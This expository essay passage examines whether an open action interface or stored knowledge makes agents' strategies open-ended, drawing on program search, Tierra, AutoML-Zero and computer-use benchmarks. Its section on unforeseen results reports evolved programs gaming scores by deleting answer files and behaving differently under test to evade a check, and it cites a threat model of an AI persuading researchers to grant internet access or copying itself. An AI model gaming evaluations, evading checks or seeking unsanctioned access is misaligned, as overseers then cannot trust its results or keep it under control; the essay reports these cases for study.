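The example leaves out alternative commands and feedback. Other commands would also find the files, but even if a million 20-character commands worked, the random typist would still need about 10^33.6 tries. Feedback makes a larger difference. If the shell confirmed each correct character immediately, the typist would need at most 1,900 tries. Feedback also helps the model. For a plan that needs ten such commands, the model would need about 10²⁴ tries if it learned only at the end whether the whole plan had worked, but about 2,560 if it could check each command before going on.

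Schmidhuber gives a real case in which the prior changed while the programming language stayed the same. His program-search system had to find a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The system's language had 73 instructions, and the essential part of the solution used seven of them. Under the initial prior, that part had a probability of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so finding it would take several years.

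Schmidhuber first had the system solve an easier problem, printing some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. That problem also required a program that calls itself. When the system returned to the Hanoi puzzle, it found a program of ten instructions, the first three of which raised the probabilities of the instructions used in the earlier solution. Although the program was longer, it now had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹. The system found it within a few days on an ordinary PC, which Schmidhuber estimates was about 1,000 times faster.

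With hindsight, he notes, a designer could have divided all the probability among the seven necessary instructions. The solution would then have had a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, but the system could no longer have expressed every computation. Giving an instruction a probability of zero has the same effect as removing it from the interface, so a prior keeps the whole reachable set discoverable only if it gives every option a nonzero probability.

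### The effective strategy set

The t/q formula makes it possible to define which strategies an agent has a realistic chance of finding. For a budget B of time and computation, the effective strategy set is

E(B) = { strategies p that achieve the goal, with t(p)/q(p) ≤ B }.

Here q(p) is the probability the agent assigns to strategy p, and t(p) is the time needed to test it. The cutoff is a convention. If the budget is exactly t/q and q is small, an agent that draws at random has about a 63% chance of trying the strategy. Schmidhuber uses the same cutoff to define an ideal, or "bias-optimal", searcher, which always solves a problem within a time limit if some solution's testing time is at most its probability times the limit.

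If each test takes a second, an agent can run 86,400 tests in a day. In that time, the random typist can expect to find a particular two-character command, but not a three-character one, which would take 857,375 tests on average. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 can expect to find a 16-token command. Running a thousand times as many tests raises these limits to four characters and 26 tokens. More computation extends both limits only slowly, because each additional character multiplies the expected number of tests by 95 and each additional token doubles it.

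A prior can make only a limited number of strategies easy to find. Each strategy in the effective strategy set needs a probability of at least t/B, and these probabilities sum to at most one, so the set has at most B/t members. With one-second tests and a budget of one day, neither the random typist nor the best-informed model can have more than 86,400 effective strategies for a particular goal. Knowledge shifts probability toward strategies that work, whereas the random typist puts nearly all of it on nonsense.

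The model's advantage over the random typist is greater across many goals than for a single goal. The typist has the same prior whether the task is to deliver a form or repair a database, but a language model produces new probabilities for each goal and after each observation, so different strategies become easy to find as these change. Its strategies can be open-ended across goals even though the effective set for any one goal and budget is finite.

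### What "knowledge" covers

The probability q combines several things that people call knowledge. To find the courier command, a model needs facts, such as what the program `grep` does. To place an order, it needs procedures, such as how to fill in a web form and respond to an error. It also needs a sense of what is worth trying, which might lead it to ask whether the office accepts scans before paying anyone. Finally, it needs general reasoning, such as working out that a parcel collected on Friday evening will arrive too late.

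Achille and Soatto give an example in which a model uses all four. Asked for the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120, it recalls a theorem that limits the possible rational zeros to 32 numbers. It tries the small ones first, finds that 2 works, divides the polynomial by x − 2, and factors what remains to get the other two zeros, 5 and −12. The theorem is a fact, the division is a procedure, starting with small numbers is a judgement about what to try, and reasoning connects the steps.

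Solomonoff argued that a designer could put almost all such knowledge, including general techniques like planning and analogy, into a single probability distribution. This makes it easier to calculate how long a search will take, but it hides where the probability came from. Reasoning can change q even when the model's stored knowledge stays the same, which would explain why effective empowerment fell when Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step. Reasoning also adds to t, so it is worthwhile when it increases q by a larger factor than it increases t.

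Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, thinks that stored knowledge can be separated from reasoning, and that agents might be better with less stored knowledge. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills a model with knowledge, and it develops internal algorithms that make the model intelligent, such as the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. Karpathy wants to keep these algorithms, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove much of the knowledge. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* describes such a core as a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

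His reason is that models rely too much on what they memorised in training. He said the agents of the time were poor at tasks unlike anything on the internet, and suggested they might do better if they remembered less. He compared what a model stores in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text in its input to working memory. A model can answer a question about a book roughly correctly from memory, but it does much better when the chapter is in its input. A cognitive core would detect gaps in its knowledge and look up what was missing.

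Knowledge can mislead a model in the way Karpathy describes. If a model gives nearly all its probability to familiar methods, it could take longer to find an unfamiliar one than a less informed searcher would. But Karpathy offered no experiment showing that knowledge usually misleads models.

Achille and Soatto recommend nearly the opposite. They argue that a general problem solver should share as much information as possible with its training data, because a fact that was irrelevant in training may help with a later task. Both they and Karpathy could be right, since their theorem concerns the best possible use of the data, while Karpathy's complaint is that actual networks use their memories badly.

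In a blog post, Sean Goedecke objects more directly that a model may need stored examples of a technique to use it, so removing the examples could remove the technique. Good reasoning may also require many parameters. Goedecke cites interpretability research by Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also had recognisable patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet".

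When Patel suggested that the core might need far fewer than a billion parameters, Karpathy replied that a model should keep some basic knowledge, because one that had to look up everything couldn't think in its head. The disagreement is therefore about how much knowledge a model should store rather than fetch through its interface.

### Ability and opportunity

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats what a system can do and what its surroundings allow as separate variables. It calls the second "affordances" and defines three kinds of capability, two of which depend on them.

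| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available affordances | The resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has | A shell and a browser |
| Absolute capabilities | What the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances | Ordering a courier, even if the model now has only ten buttons |
| Contextual capabilities | What it could do now, with its current affordances | Searching the user's files through the shell |
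| Reachable capabilities | Its contextual capabilities, plus what it could do with further affordances it could obtain from here | Ordering on account, after opening an account with the courier company |

In one example from Sharkey and colleagues, a chatbot in cold storage keeps its absolute capability to chat but has no contextual capability to do so until somebody loads and runs it. They conclude that absolute capabilities and affordances are "orthogonal". More affordances increase a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leave its absolute capabilities unchanged.

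Philosophers make a similar distinction between general ability and opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player miles from a court and without a racquet. She still has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability, which also requires that everything she needs to serve be in place. The ten-button model resembles this player. Opportunity can also exist without ability. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, notes that British citizens are "able" to apply for a British passport whether or not they can fill in the form correctly. The evolving population of programs resembles a citizen who cannot complete the form.

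Kittle argues that abilities can also be general by applying in a wide range of circumstances. One person might be able to memorise a pack of cards only while listening to a particular song, and another while listening to any music. Neither loses the ability when no music is playing, but the second person's ability is broader. An open-ended agent needs this breadth. A model that can order a courier only through one familiar website has the ability, but won't be able to use it if the site changes.

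The word "could" in these definitions needs care, because a system can have some chance of producing an output without having the ability to produce it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and chooses every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing anything a language model can, including a perfect answer to any question, yet they conclude that "very few ability claims are actually true of UNIFORM". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related distinction between being able to do something in a simple sense, as somebody who rolls a six was able to roll it, and having control over the result.

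Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They define trying by the model's behaviour, without assuming that it has intentions. For example, a model counts as trying to add 23 and 34 if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. A model told to answer 57 to every question would get this sum right but fail the test.

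They also suggest measuring how available an action is to a language model in a given situation by the total probability of all the outputs that would count as performing it. This is close to the q of the search formula. An action is unavailable if no possible output would count as performing it, which is why the ten-button model can't write to a courier. If the right outputs exist but have a probability of 10^−39.6, the agent can perform the action but will almost certainly never do so.

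### Whether the two are independent

Sharkey and colleagues' orthogonality claim is true by definition. Absolute capabilities already include what a system could do with every hypothetical tool, so giving it a real browser adds nothing to them. For the same reason, the ten-button model and the model with the shell have the same absolute capabilities. But that definition doesn't show that knowledge and interface contribute separately to what an agent achieves, or that one cannot provide the other.

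The definition also depends on what counts as part of the system. Sharkey and colleagues include standing instructions and searchable databases. They say that adding the manual for some hacking software to a model's instructions may change its absolute capabilities, whereas supplying a browser when the same manual is on a website changes only its affordances. Yet the model may read the same text and use it in the same way in both cases. Harding and Sharadin draw a narrower boundary. They identify the model with the function that its trained parameters compute, and treat prompts and tools as background conditions. This avoids the inconsistency but creates another difficulty, because a prompt could contain the answer. Their test for trying is meant to exclude cases in which the model merely repeats it.

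Access to information can replace stored knowledge. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could do it with a calculator it found on the web. The courier command shows how much time a lookup can save. If the model gives the correct token for `grep`'s options, one of the command's eight tokens, a probability of only 1 in 1,000, it needs about 128,000 tries, or a day and a half at one per second. If reading the manual takes ten seconds and restores that probability to 0.5, the expected time falls to under five minutes.

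The model must already know enough to open the manual and understand it. The random typist could open the same manual by chance, but its next command would still be random. An agent gains useful knowledge through an interface only if it can use the information there to improve its later choices.

A model can also use its knowledge to make new tools. If it has a shell and a network connection but no browser, it can write a short program to download web pages. It can also save the courier command under a two-character name, which the random typist could then run after about 9,025 tries instead of 10^39.6. Similarly, a designer who adds a button marked "order a courier" builds knowledge into the interface, and an agent that chooses at random among ten buttons will press it after about ten tries. A tool can therefore make an agent more effective by storing what somebody else knew, without the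 agent knowing any more.

Sharkey and colleagues describe how a capable system might gain affordances its developers didn't intend. For example, a system whose only contact with the world is a terminal used by researchers might persuade them to connect it to the internet. They also expect highly capable systems to be more attractive to thieves and better at copying themselves elsewhere. For these reasons, they say that absolute capabilities and affordances may become positively correlated when capabilities are high, even though the two are orthogonal by definition.

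None of these conversions enlarges the original reachable set, provided its horizon is long enough. The shell could already run the download program, and the researchers could already have connected the system to the internet. Knowledge makes such sequences likely enough to occur, but it cannot create a channel where none exists. If all ten buttons send fixed messages, and nothing that follows from them gives the model another way to act, then no amount of knowledge will let it write a program or argue for a browser. An open interface can give an agent access to knowledge it lacks, but the evolving population of programs would have no way to learn from the manuals on the web even if it were connected to all of them.

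## Program search with Turing-complete actions and no world knowledge

If an open interface were enough to make an agent's strategies open-ended, systems that write and run their own programs should have open-ended strategies even when they know nothing about the world. Program search comes close to testing this. It generates and tests programs automatically, often in a Turing-complete language, and most versions run the same loop as the evolving population in the opening example:

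1. Represent each candidate as something software can alter, usually a list of instructions.
2. Vary it by making a copy with random changes, such as a deleted instruction or a different memory address.
3. Run the altered copy.
4. Score the result, for example by counting how many tests it passes.
5. Select the better scorers as parents of the next candidates and discard others.

The software has no information about which edits to a program are likely to help, so any direction in the search comes from the score. Some systems have no explicit score, but selection still happens because programs that copy themselves faster than their neighbours become more common.

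### Self-copying programs in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray designed Tierra so that programs would compete without an explicit score. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he noted that instruction sets like Tierra's can carry out universal computation, which suggested to him that evolving machine code "should be able to generate any level of complexity". His hope rested on much the same idea as the claim that an open action interface is enough for open-endedness.

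Tierra runs on a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program, or "creature", occupies a block of this memory and has its own simulated processor, which runs briefly in turn. A creature can write only to its own block and one other it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and run other creatures' code. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing creatures, mostly those that are old or have produced many errors. Random bit flips in the memory and in new copies supply the variation.

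Ray began each run with a single creature of 80 instructions that only copied itself. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, reserved a block of that size, and copied itself into the block one instruction at a time.

Flipping one bit of this ancestor can produce a parasite. The bit is in the pattern that marks the copying routine, and flipping it makes that pattern identical to the end marker. The creature then calculates its length as 45 instructions and leaves the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but it searches a few hundred instructions in each direction for the missing routine, and if a neighbour has it, the offspring runs the neighbour's code to copy itself.

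This discovery needed little luck. The ancestor is 400 bits long, and copying flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so this particular error should occur once in roughly 5,000 to 12,500 copies. Each copy takes 813 instructions to make, so the population would have to execute about 4 to 10 million instructions. Ray typically saw parasites within the first few million, which is about what we would expect from blind chance, given that parasites can also arise in other ways.

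Later, some creatures of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite could still reproduce among them. Hyper-parasites appeared next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine reset the parasite's processor, which then made copies of the hyper-parasite from that point on. After hyper-parasites had wiped out the parasites, 61-instruction creatures appeared that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Later still, 27-instruction cheaters located between these creatures captured the processor as control passed from one to the next.

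Ray designed none of these strategies. They differ in kind, but they all depend on the same feature of the interface, which lets creatures run each other's code. Without it, a creature could still have become shorter or faster, but it could not have become a parasite.

Novelty then levelled off. In the longest runs, which executed up to 2.86 billion instructions, creatures stayed close to the ancestor's size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another one or two million, they were replaced by creatures about 400 to 800 instructions long, and Ray did not see these communities settle at substantially larger or smaller sizes. Two communities died out soon after their dominant sizes moved into the range of 700 to 1,400 instructions. The error rate had stayed the same while the programs grew, so probably almost no copy was accurate any more. One run with selection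 for large size produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions, but length alone is weak evidence of variety in what programs do.

Ray wrote in *Evolution of Complexity*, an undated later paper, that Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis" after a long and rich beginning. Taylor likewise notes in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems* that another decade of research produced no remarkable innovations. He blames the fixed set of instructions for interacting with the environment, and asks how a creature could evolve a sensor for the system's clock. A longer search would not help if no instruction gives access to the clock, because then no sequence of instructions can read it.

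Tierra doesn't show whether an open interface would be enough. Like a model with only the sealed interpreter, its creatures had universal computation but could affect almost nothing outside their own world. Ray described that world as having no connection to the physical one. He chose this partly for safety, since programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

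Ray also had a technical reason, which was that almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code. He therefore designed a language with only 32 instructions and no numerical arguments, in which a jump goes to the nearest matching pattern instead of a numbered address. Ray used his own knowledge to make working programs less rare, even though the creatures had none.

### Tierra on a real network

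Ray next tried to give these programs a larger and more varied world. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) proposes spreading them across a network of thousands of computers, using their spare processor time. Ray hoped for a digital counterpart to the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared. This project, Network Tierra, is the closest historical case of a blind program search with access to a network.

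Network Tierra gave its creatures narrow access to the computers it ran on. They could collect data about conditions on other machines and move between machines, which let them look for spare processor time. The best machine to occupy kept changing, because Network Tierra ran in the background on each computer and went to sleep when somebody used the keyboard. *Containment*, a part of the proposal, explains that creatures could run only on the simulated computer and that the network version would confine them to a virtual sub-network. On the real machine they were only data. The *Network Tierra FAQ* compares the arrangement to the web, where a browser can read the files that a server offers but no others on the same machine. The design gave creatures no way to send an email or fill in a form.

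Ray hoped in particular for something like the change from single-celled to many-celled life. A "cell" is one of several processors that run the same program at once, and two cells are of different types if they run different parts of it. According to *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, the designers had to add two instructions to the language before many-celled programs could evolve.

In *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999), the first creature on the network already had ten cells. Two were reproductive cells, which each copied half of the program. The other eight were sensory cells, which each collected data from a different machine, then compared their results and recommended where to send the offspring.

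In the main result of Ray's *Evolution of Complexity*, the sensory cells split into two groups that did different parts of the work, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. Ray considered this the first sign that his approach could increase complexity, though the change is very small compared with the Cambrian explosion. The creatures became better organised for sensing the network and choosing a machine, which their ancestor could already do, but they gained no new way of affecting anything outside Tierra.

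In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, Ray suggested that this disappointing result might mean digital evolution had not yet had enough time and space, or that computers are a poorer medium for evolution than chemistry. The virtual sub-network may also have offered too little to discover. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not vary the search method or the creatures' limited reach very much. It also does not show what blind search would do with unrestricted access to the internet.

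### Replicators without an ancestor

Ray had to write the first self-copying program himself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues removed this requirement in *Computational Life* (2024). They started with random programs that could not copy themselves, in several simple programming languages and machine instruction sets, and let the programs interact and modify one another without any explicit score. Self-copying programs tended to arise anyway, with or without random background mutations, and more complex dynamics followed.

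*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes a similar, earlier result, in which John Koza found self-copying programs in Lisp by random search. Some languages evidently contain self-copying programs that are short or common enough to be found by chance.

Self-copying is also an unusually favourable target for a search without knowledge, because a program that copies itself persists and spreads without anybody recognising it. A program that happened to compute a courier's delivery times would gain no such advantage. The interface also stays fixed while the programs rewrite one another. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that *Computational Life* uses a fixed interpreter, the software that gives each instruction its effect.

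### How rare good programs are

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) used program search to look for complete machine-learning algorithms and measured how hard the search was.

Each candidate program has three parts: Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer for an example, and Learn then adjusts the memory using the correct answer. The programs draw on 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding numbers, taking a sine and multiplying matrices. Real and colleagues left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning. A candidate can read and write only its own small memory, and the surrounding software takes one value from that memory as the prediction. The programs themselves contain no loops or function calls, so the language as used is not Turing-complete, but it still permits an enormous number of programs.

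The main search starts with a population of empty programs. At each step, it picks some of them at random, typically ten, and copies the most accurate one. It then usually changes the copy by adding or removing an instruction, altering an argument, or replacing a whole part with random instructions. The copy replaces the oldest program in the population.

To estimate how rare good programs are, Real and colleagues generated programs at random and counted those that beat a hand-designed reference. For linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers, about one program in 10⁷ did. For the hardest of the simple tasks, as few as one in 10¹² did. The experiments allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the length of each part of the program in advance, so good programs would presumably be rarer with the full list of operations and no fixed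 length.

Evolution was about five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. On data from a small neural network, random search found nothing, while evolution reconstructed both the network and backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change to reduce a network's errors.

The rediscovery of backpropagation is the project's best-known result, but the experiment's design helped the search find it. The search could use only operations found in a two-layer network trained this way, and Predict had to consist of exactly three instructions drawn from three permitted operations. Backpropagation appeared when Real and colleagues scored each program on many tasks with different weights, such as 100. When they used only one task, the winning program had the right weights written into it and didn't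 need to learn.

They then removed most of these restrictions and ran the search on small images. The best evolved program classified 84.06% of unseen images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear method. The evolved program added noise to its input, rescaled its updates and combined weights from different stages of training, all of which resemble techniques researchers had already developed.

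In further experiments, Real and colleagues started from the rediscovered neural network instead of empty programs and found that changing the task changed what evolved. When programs had little time to train, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrank over time, a well-known way to train quickly. With ten times as much training, only 3 of 30 runs did. These runs began with a working neural network, but the earlier runs produced real inventions from empty programs, in a space of programs that no one could list. In both cases, every invention was a better way of turning examples into predictions, because the programs could affect nothing else and were scored on nothing else.

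### Results that nobody foresaw

Other searches have produced results much further from what their designers intended. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 accounts of such results from the researchers involved. They selected striking accounts from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such results can happen but not how often.

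In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

The network had no information about memory or how its opponents worked. The strategy was possible because the network's output could represent very large coordinates, the rules allowed a move anywhere, and its opponents reserved memory according to where it moved. A program on an ordinary three-by-three board could not have done this. The strategy was easy to find because one unusual move was enough and led directly to wins.

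GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, had access to something closer to a real computer. In one experiment, it scored each program by comparing the program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the answer files, which nobody had isolated from the programs being tested, and the scoring software treated the missing files as a perfect match for every program. In another project, a limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none.

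Simulators allowed many similar results, some of which exploited the score and others errors in the software.

| Intended result | What the search produced | What allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that walk fast | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over | The score measured average speed over ten seconds, including the fall |
| Creatures that swim | Bodies that twitched small parts and moved at impossible speeds | Calculation errors accumulated during fast motion and supplied free energy |
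| Software that brakes a landing aircraft smoothly | Enormous braking forces | The simulator sometimes recorded a force too large to store as zero |
| A low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point | The physics model did not rule this out |
| A high score in the video game Q*bert | Nearly a million points, against a previous best of about 24,000 | After a certain sequence of moves, the game stayed on the first level and kept awarding points |

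In each of these cases, the designers misunderstood either what their score rewarded or T, the rule that determines what follows from an action. The search used no knowledge of either, so it tried actions that an informed person would have dismissed. For example, an engineer who understands aircraft would not try to break the landing gear with an enormous force. Lacking knowledge can therefore help a search find strategies that people overlook, which supports Karpathy's worry that knowledge can narrow a search.

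Removing an action doesn't always remove its effects. In one simulated experiment, researchers stopped a robot's gripper from opening and closing, expecting that the arm could only push a box around. But the search found a way to strike the box that forced the gripper open, and the robot then held the box firmly and moved it to many places.

Evolved programs can behave differently during a test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he paused his system after every mutation, measured the new program in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds still rose, because the test always supplied the same inputs and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, programs evolved to use the speed-enhancing behaviour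 only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. The programs didn't need to know they were being tested, since the deletions removed every new program that copied faster than its parent during the test.

### A radio from ten transistors

Some searches work on physical circuits, where nobody has listed every effect a component can have. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, in this case at 25,000 cycles per second. The search could connect ten transistors through a grid of programmable switches. A computer set the switches for each candidate circuit, measured its output and scored it.

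Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. In other runs, circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio signals from computers in the same laboratory. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high electrical resistance that the receiver needed.

Nobody had given the circuits a radio sensor or listed radio waves among their inputs. Bird and Layzell argue that the circuits could still pick up radio waves because they were in the physical world, had parts with no fixed function and were sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. The circuits' actual interface also included equipment in the room. Some other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current could flow through it, and some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged.

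Bird and Layzell conclude that a simulation could not in practice evolve a new sensor in this way, because its programmer must specify in advance how each stimulus affects each component. This fits Taylor's complaint about Tierra and helps explain why Tierra stopped producing novelty. Their argument is less convincing when extended to unexpected effects in general, because programmers may not foresee everything their code can do. The tic-tac-toe network and GenProg both found unplanned effects in ordinary software.

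The radio and the tic-tac-toe network also show that surprising results don't require a Turing-complete language. The radio was made from ten transistors, and the network only chose moves on a board. Both affected something that their designers had not fully described. Tierra's creatures had little opportunity to do this, even though their instruction set was universal.

### Why the surprises stay local

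These cases suggest that a system doesn't need knowledge of the world to find strategies that people have not listed. They are much weaker evidence that it can do without such knowledge when a strategy takes many steps. Deleting some files or playing one distant move brings an immediate reward. Longer achievements, such as backpropagation, relied on a score that ranked slightly better programs above slightly worse ones.

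Without such a score, Layzell's search could not get started. He had rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation, and randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. He had to reward any strong output, including noise, which made it possible to find oscillators but also made the radio possible. Real and colleagues similarly attribute evolution's advantage over random search to intermediate discoveries that later ones could build on.

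A search can sometimes succeed even when an intermediate step lowers the score. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs evolved to test whether two 32-bit numbers were equal, using between 17 and 43 instructions. About half the populations succeeded. In two cases, a mutation halved the program's fitness before a later one completed the function. But such a drop has to be brief, because the damaged program must survive until the next useful mutation.

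Someone who thinks open-endedness comes from the action interface could answer that evolution on Earth also began without knowledge and eventually produced human minds. Ray makes this point too, but notes that evolution has proved its power only in chemistry. The programs that came to dominate his longest Tierra runs held only about 2,000 to 4,000 bits, at five bits per instruction. These experiments therefore don't rule out that blind search could achieve far more with a richer world and a much larger search budget. However, an agent that has to finish a task within days can only do as much searching as its budget allows in that time.

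AutoML-Zero's largest experiments used 10,000 processors, each of which could test between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second. In five days, they could run roughly 10¹³ tests. With that many tries, an agent typing at random into a shell could expect to find a particular six-character command, but not the 20-character courier command from earlier. Tests in the real world are also much slower.

Evolution would do better than random typing if the score rewarded progress. A designer could give points for opening a courier's website, more for entering the right address, and more for choosing a delivery before Friday. But the designer would already have thought of hiring a courier, and would have to put knowledge of how couriers work into the score. A score that rewards only the form's arrival allows any method, but it is zero for almost every program the search will try.

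## The same interface with and without a pretrained model

A blind search could hire a courier only if its designer put knowledge of couriers into the score. Pretraining puts knowledge into the searching system itself. Researchers have added pretrained models in two areas while leaving the action interface much the same. They gave language models the keyboard and mouse that earlier agents had used, and they replaced the random program changes in evolutionary systems with changes proposed by language models.

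### Keyboard and mouse before pretraining

In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform where an agent saw the pixels of a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI wanted to offer agents any task that a person can do at a computer. A keyboard and mouse are an open interface because an agent can use them to operate a web browser, an email program or a shell. But the agents of the time had no pretrained language model, so they began with almost no knowledge of websites or offices.

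*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) tested this kind of interface on 100 small web tasks. Agents trained by imitating people and by reinforcement learning completed a range of the tasks.

Shi and colleagues also built tasks from real flight-booking websites, where random agents scored zero. To make learning possible, they had the agent enter text by selecting words from the user's query instead of typing freely.

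An agent that types 13 characters at random from the 26 letters and the space would enter "san francisco" about once in 27¹³, or 4 × 10¹⁸, tries. If it instead selects one or more consecutive words from a 20-word query, it has only 210 options. The designers knew that the right words would be in the query, and they built this knowledge into the interface. As a result, the agent could type only what the query contained. It could fill in the booking form but could not write to the airline about a later flight.

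### Demonstrations in place of pretraining

Five years later, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, used an expanded version of the same suite, with 104 tasks. Their agent could move the mouse, click, scroll and press keys. It had no pretrained language model and learned everything from these tasks, including the meanings of the 370 words in its vocabulary.

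The agent instead learned from more than 2.4 million demonstrations, which took 77 people about 6,300 hours to record. It was trained to imitate them while also practising the tasks through reinforcement learning. Its average score across the suite matched the human average. Imitation alone and reinforcement learning alone both did much worse.

Humphreys and colleagues then varied the amount of data. With a thousandth of the demonstrations, or about six hours, the agent did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Performance kept rising as they added data, up to the full set. Shi and colleagues had also combined imitation with reinforcement learning, but they had only 17 hours of demonstrations and their agents did not score highly. Their agents trained by imitation alone solved only 5% more tasks than an agent acting at random. Humphreys and colleagues ran each condition only once,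 so small differences mean little. Still, theirs is the cleanest comparison available for keyboard and mouse, because they kept the tasks, interface and neural network the same while changing the amount of human behaviour in the training data.

The agent also learned from the human demonstrations how to enter text by dragging it with the mouse. It normally chose text from a list of strings supplied with each task, a restriction much like the pointers in *World of Bits*. When Humphreys and colleagues removed the list, the agent filled in forms by highlighting words in the instructions and dragging them into the right box instead. The mouse had always allowed this, but an agent clicking at random would be very unlikely to discover it.

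Demonstrations could therefore replace language pretraining for these 104 tasks, but it is much less clear that they could do so for open-ended work. The agent had an average of about 23,000 demonstrations per task, each around nine seconds long, and Humphreys and colleagues tested it on the same kinds of task. The details varied, so it could not simply memorise the answers. It also needed less practice on each task when it trained on all of them together, which suggests that some skills carried over. But we can't infer from either result what it would do with a task that nobody had demonstrated.

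One of the agent's two complete failures was the "terminal" task, in which it had to find and delete a file by typing Unix commands. It scored zero, although it could press the necessary keys and did well on other typing tasks. Humphreys and colleagues did not find out why. Most of their human participants had never used a Unix terminal and needed training before they did well. An agent can do more from the terminal than from any other part of a computer, but in this case having access to it and seeing demonstrations of its use were not enough.

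Demonstrations at this rate would also be impractical for long tasks. If a task takes a person an hour and a half, recording it 23,000 times would take about 35,000 hours. Pretraining avoids the need for these recordings because people have already written about couriers, spreadsheets and shell commands for their own reasons. The 2022 result shows that an agent can get useful knowledge from a source other than text. It doesn't support the idea that an open interface is enough by itself, because the same agent did much worse without the demonstrations.

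### Pretrained models at the same controls

The best-known current tests of computer use are the OSWorld benchmarks, in which agents work on a real desktop with programs such as a browser, an office suite and an image editor. A typical task in the original version takes a person about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results up to 7 August 2026 for a revised version of this test. It separates systems that had only the screen, keyboard and mouse from those that could also run code directly. All the results below are from runs of up to 100 steps.

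| System | Date of result | Separate code channel | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | July 2025 | No | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | No | 35.6% |
| OpenCUA-72B (preview) | October 2025 | No | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | No | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | No | 86.0% |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | Yes | 83.6% |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | July 2026 | Yes | 90.2% |

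The best system overall could run code, but Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks without a separate code channel. Its score was more than double that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the same kind of interface and the same step limit. Most of that improvement must therefore come from differences between the models themselves.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses. It reads the policy, finds receipts in an email account, matches them with bank records, and recovers missing employee details from an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the agent should claim. If the records conflict, the agent has to ask the user.

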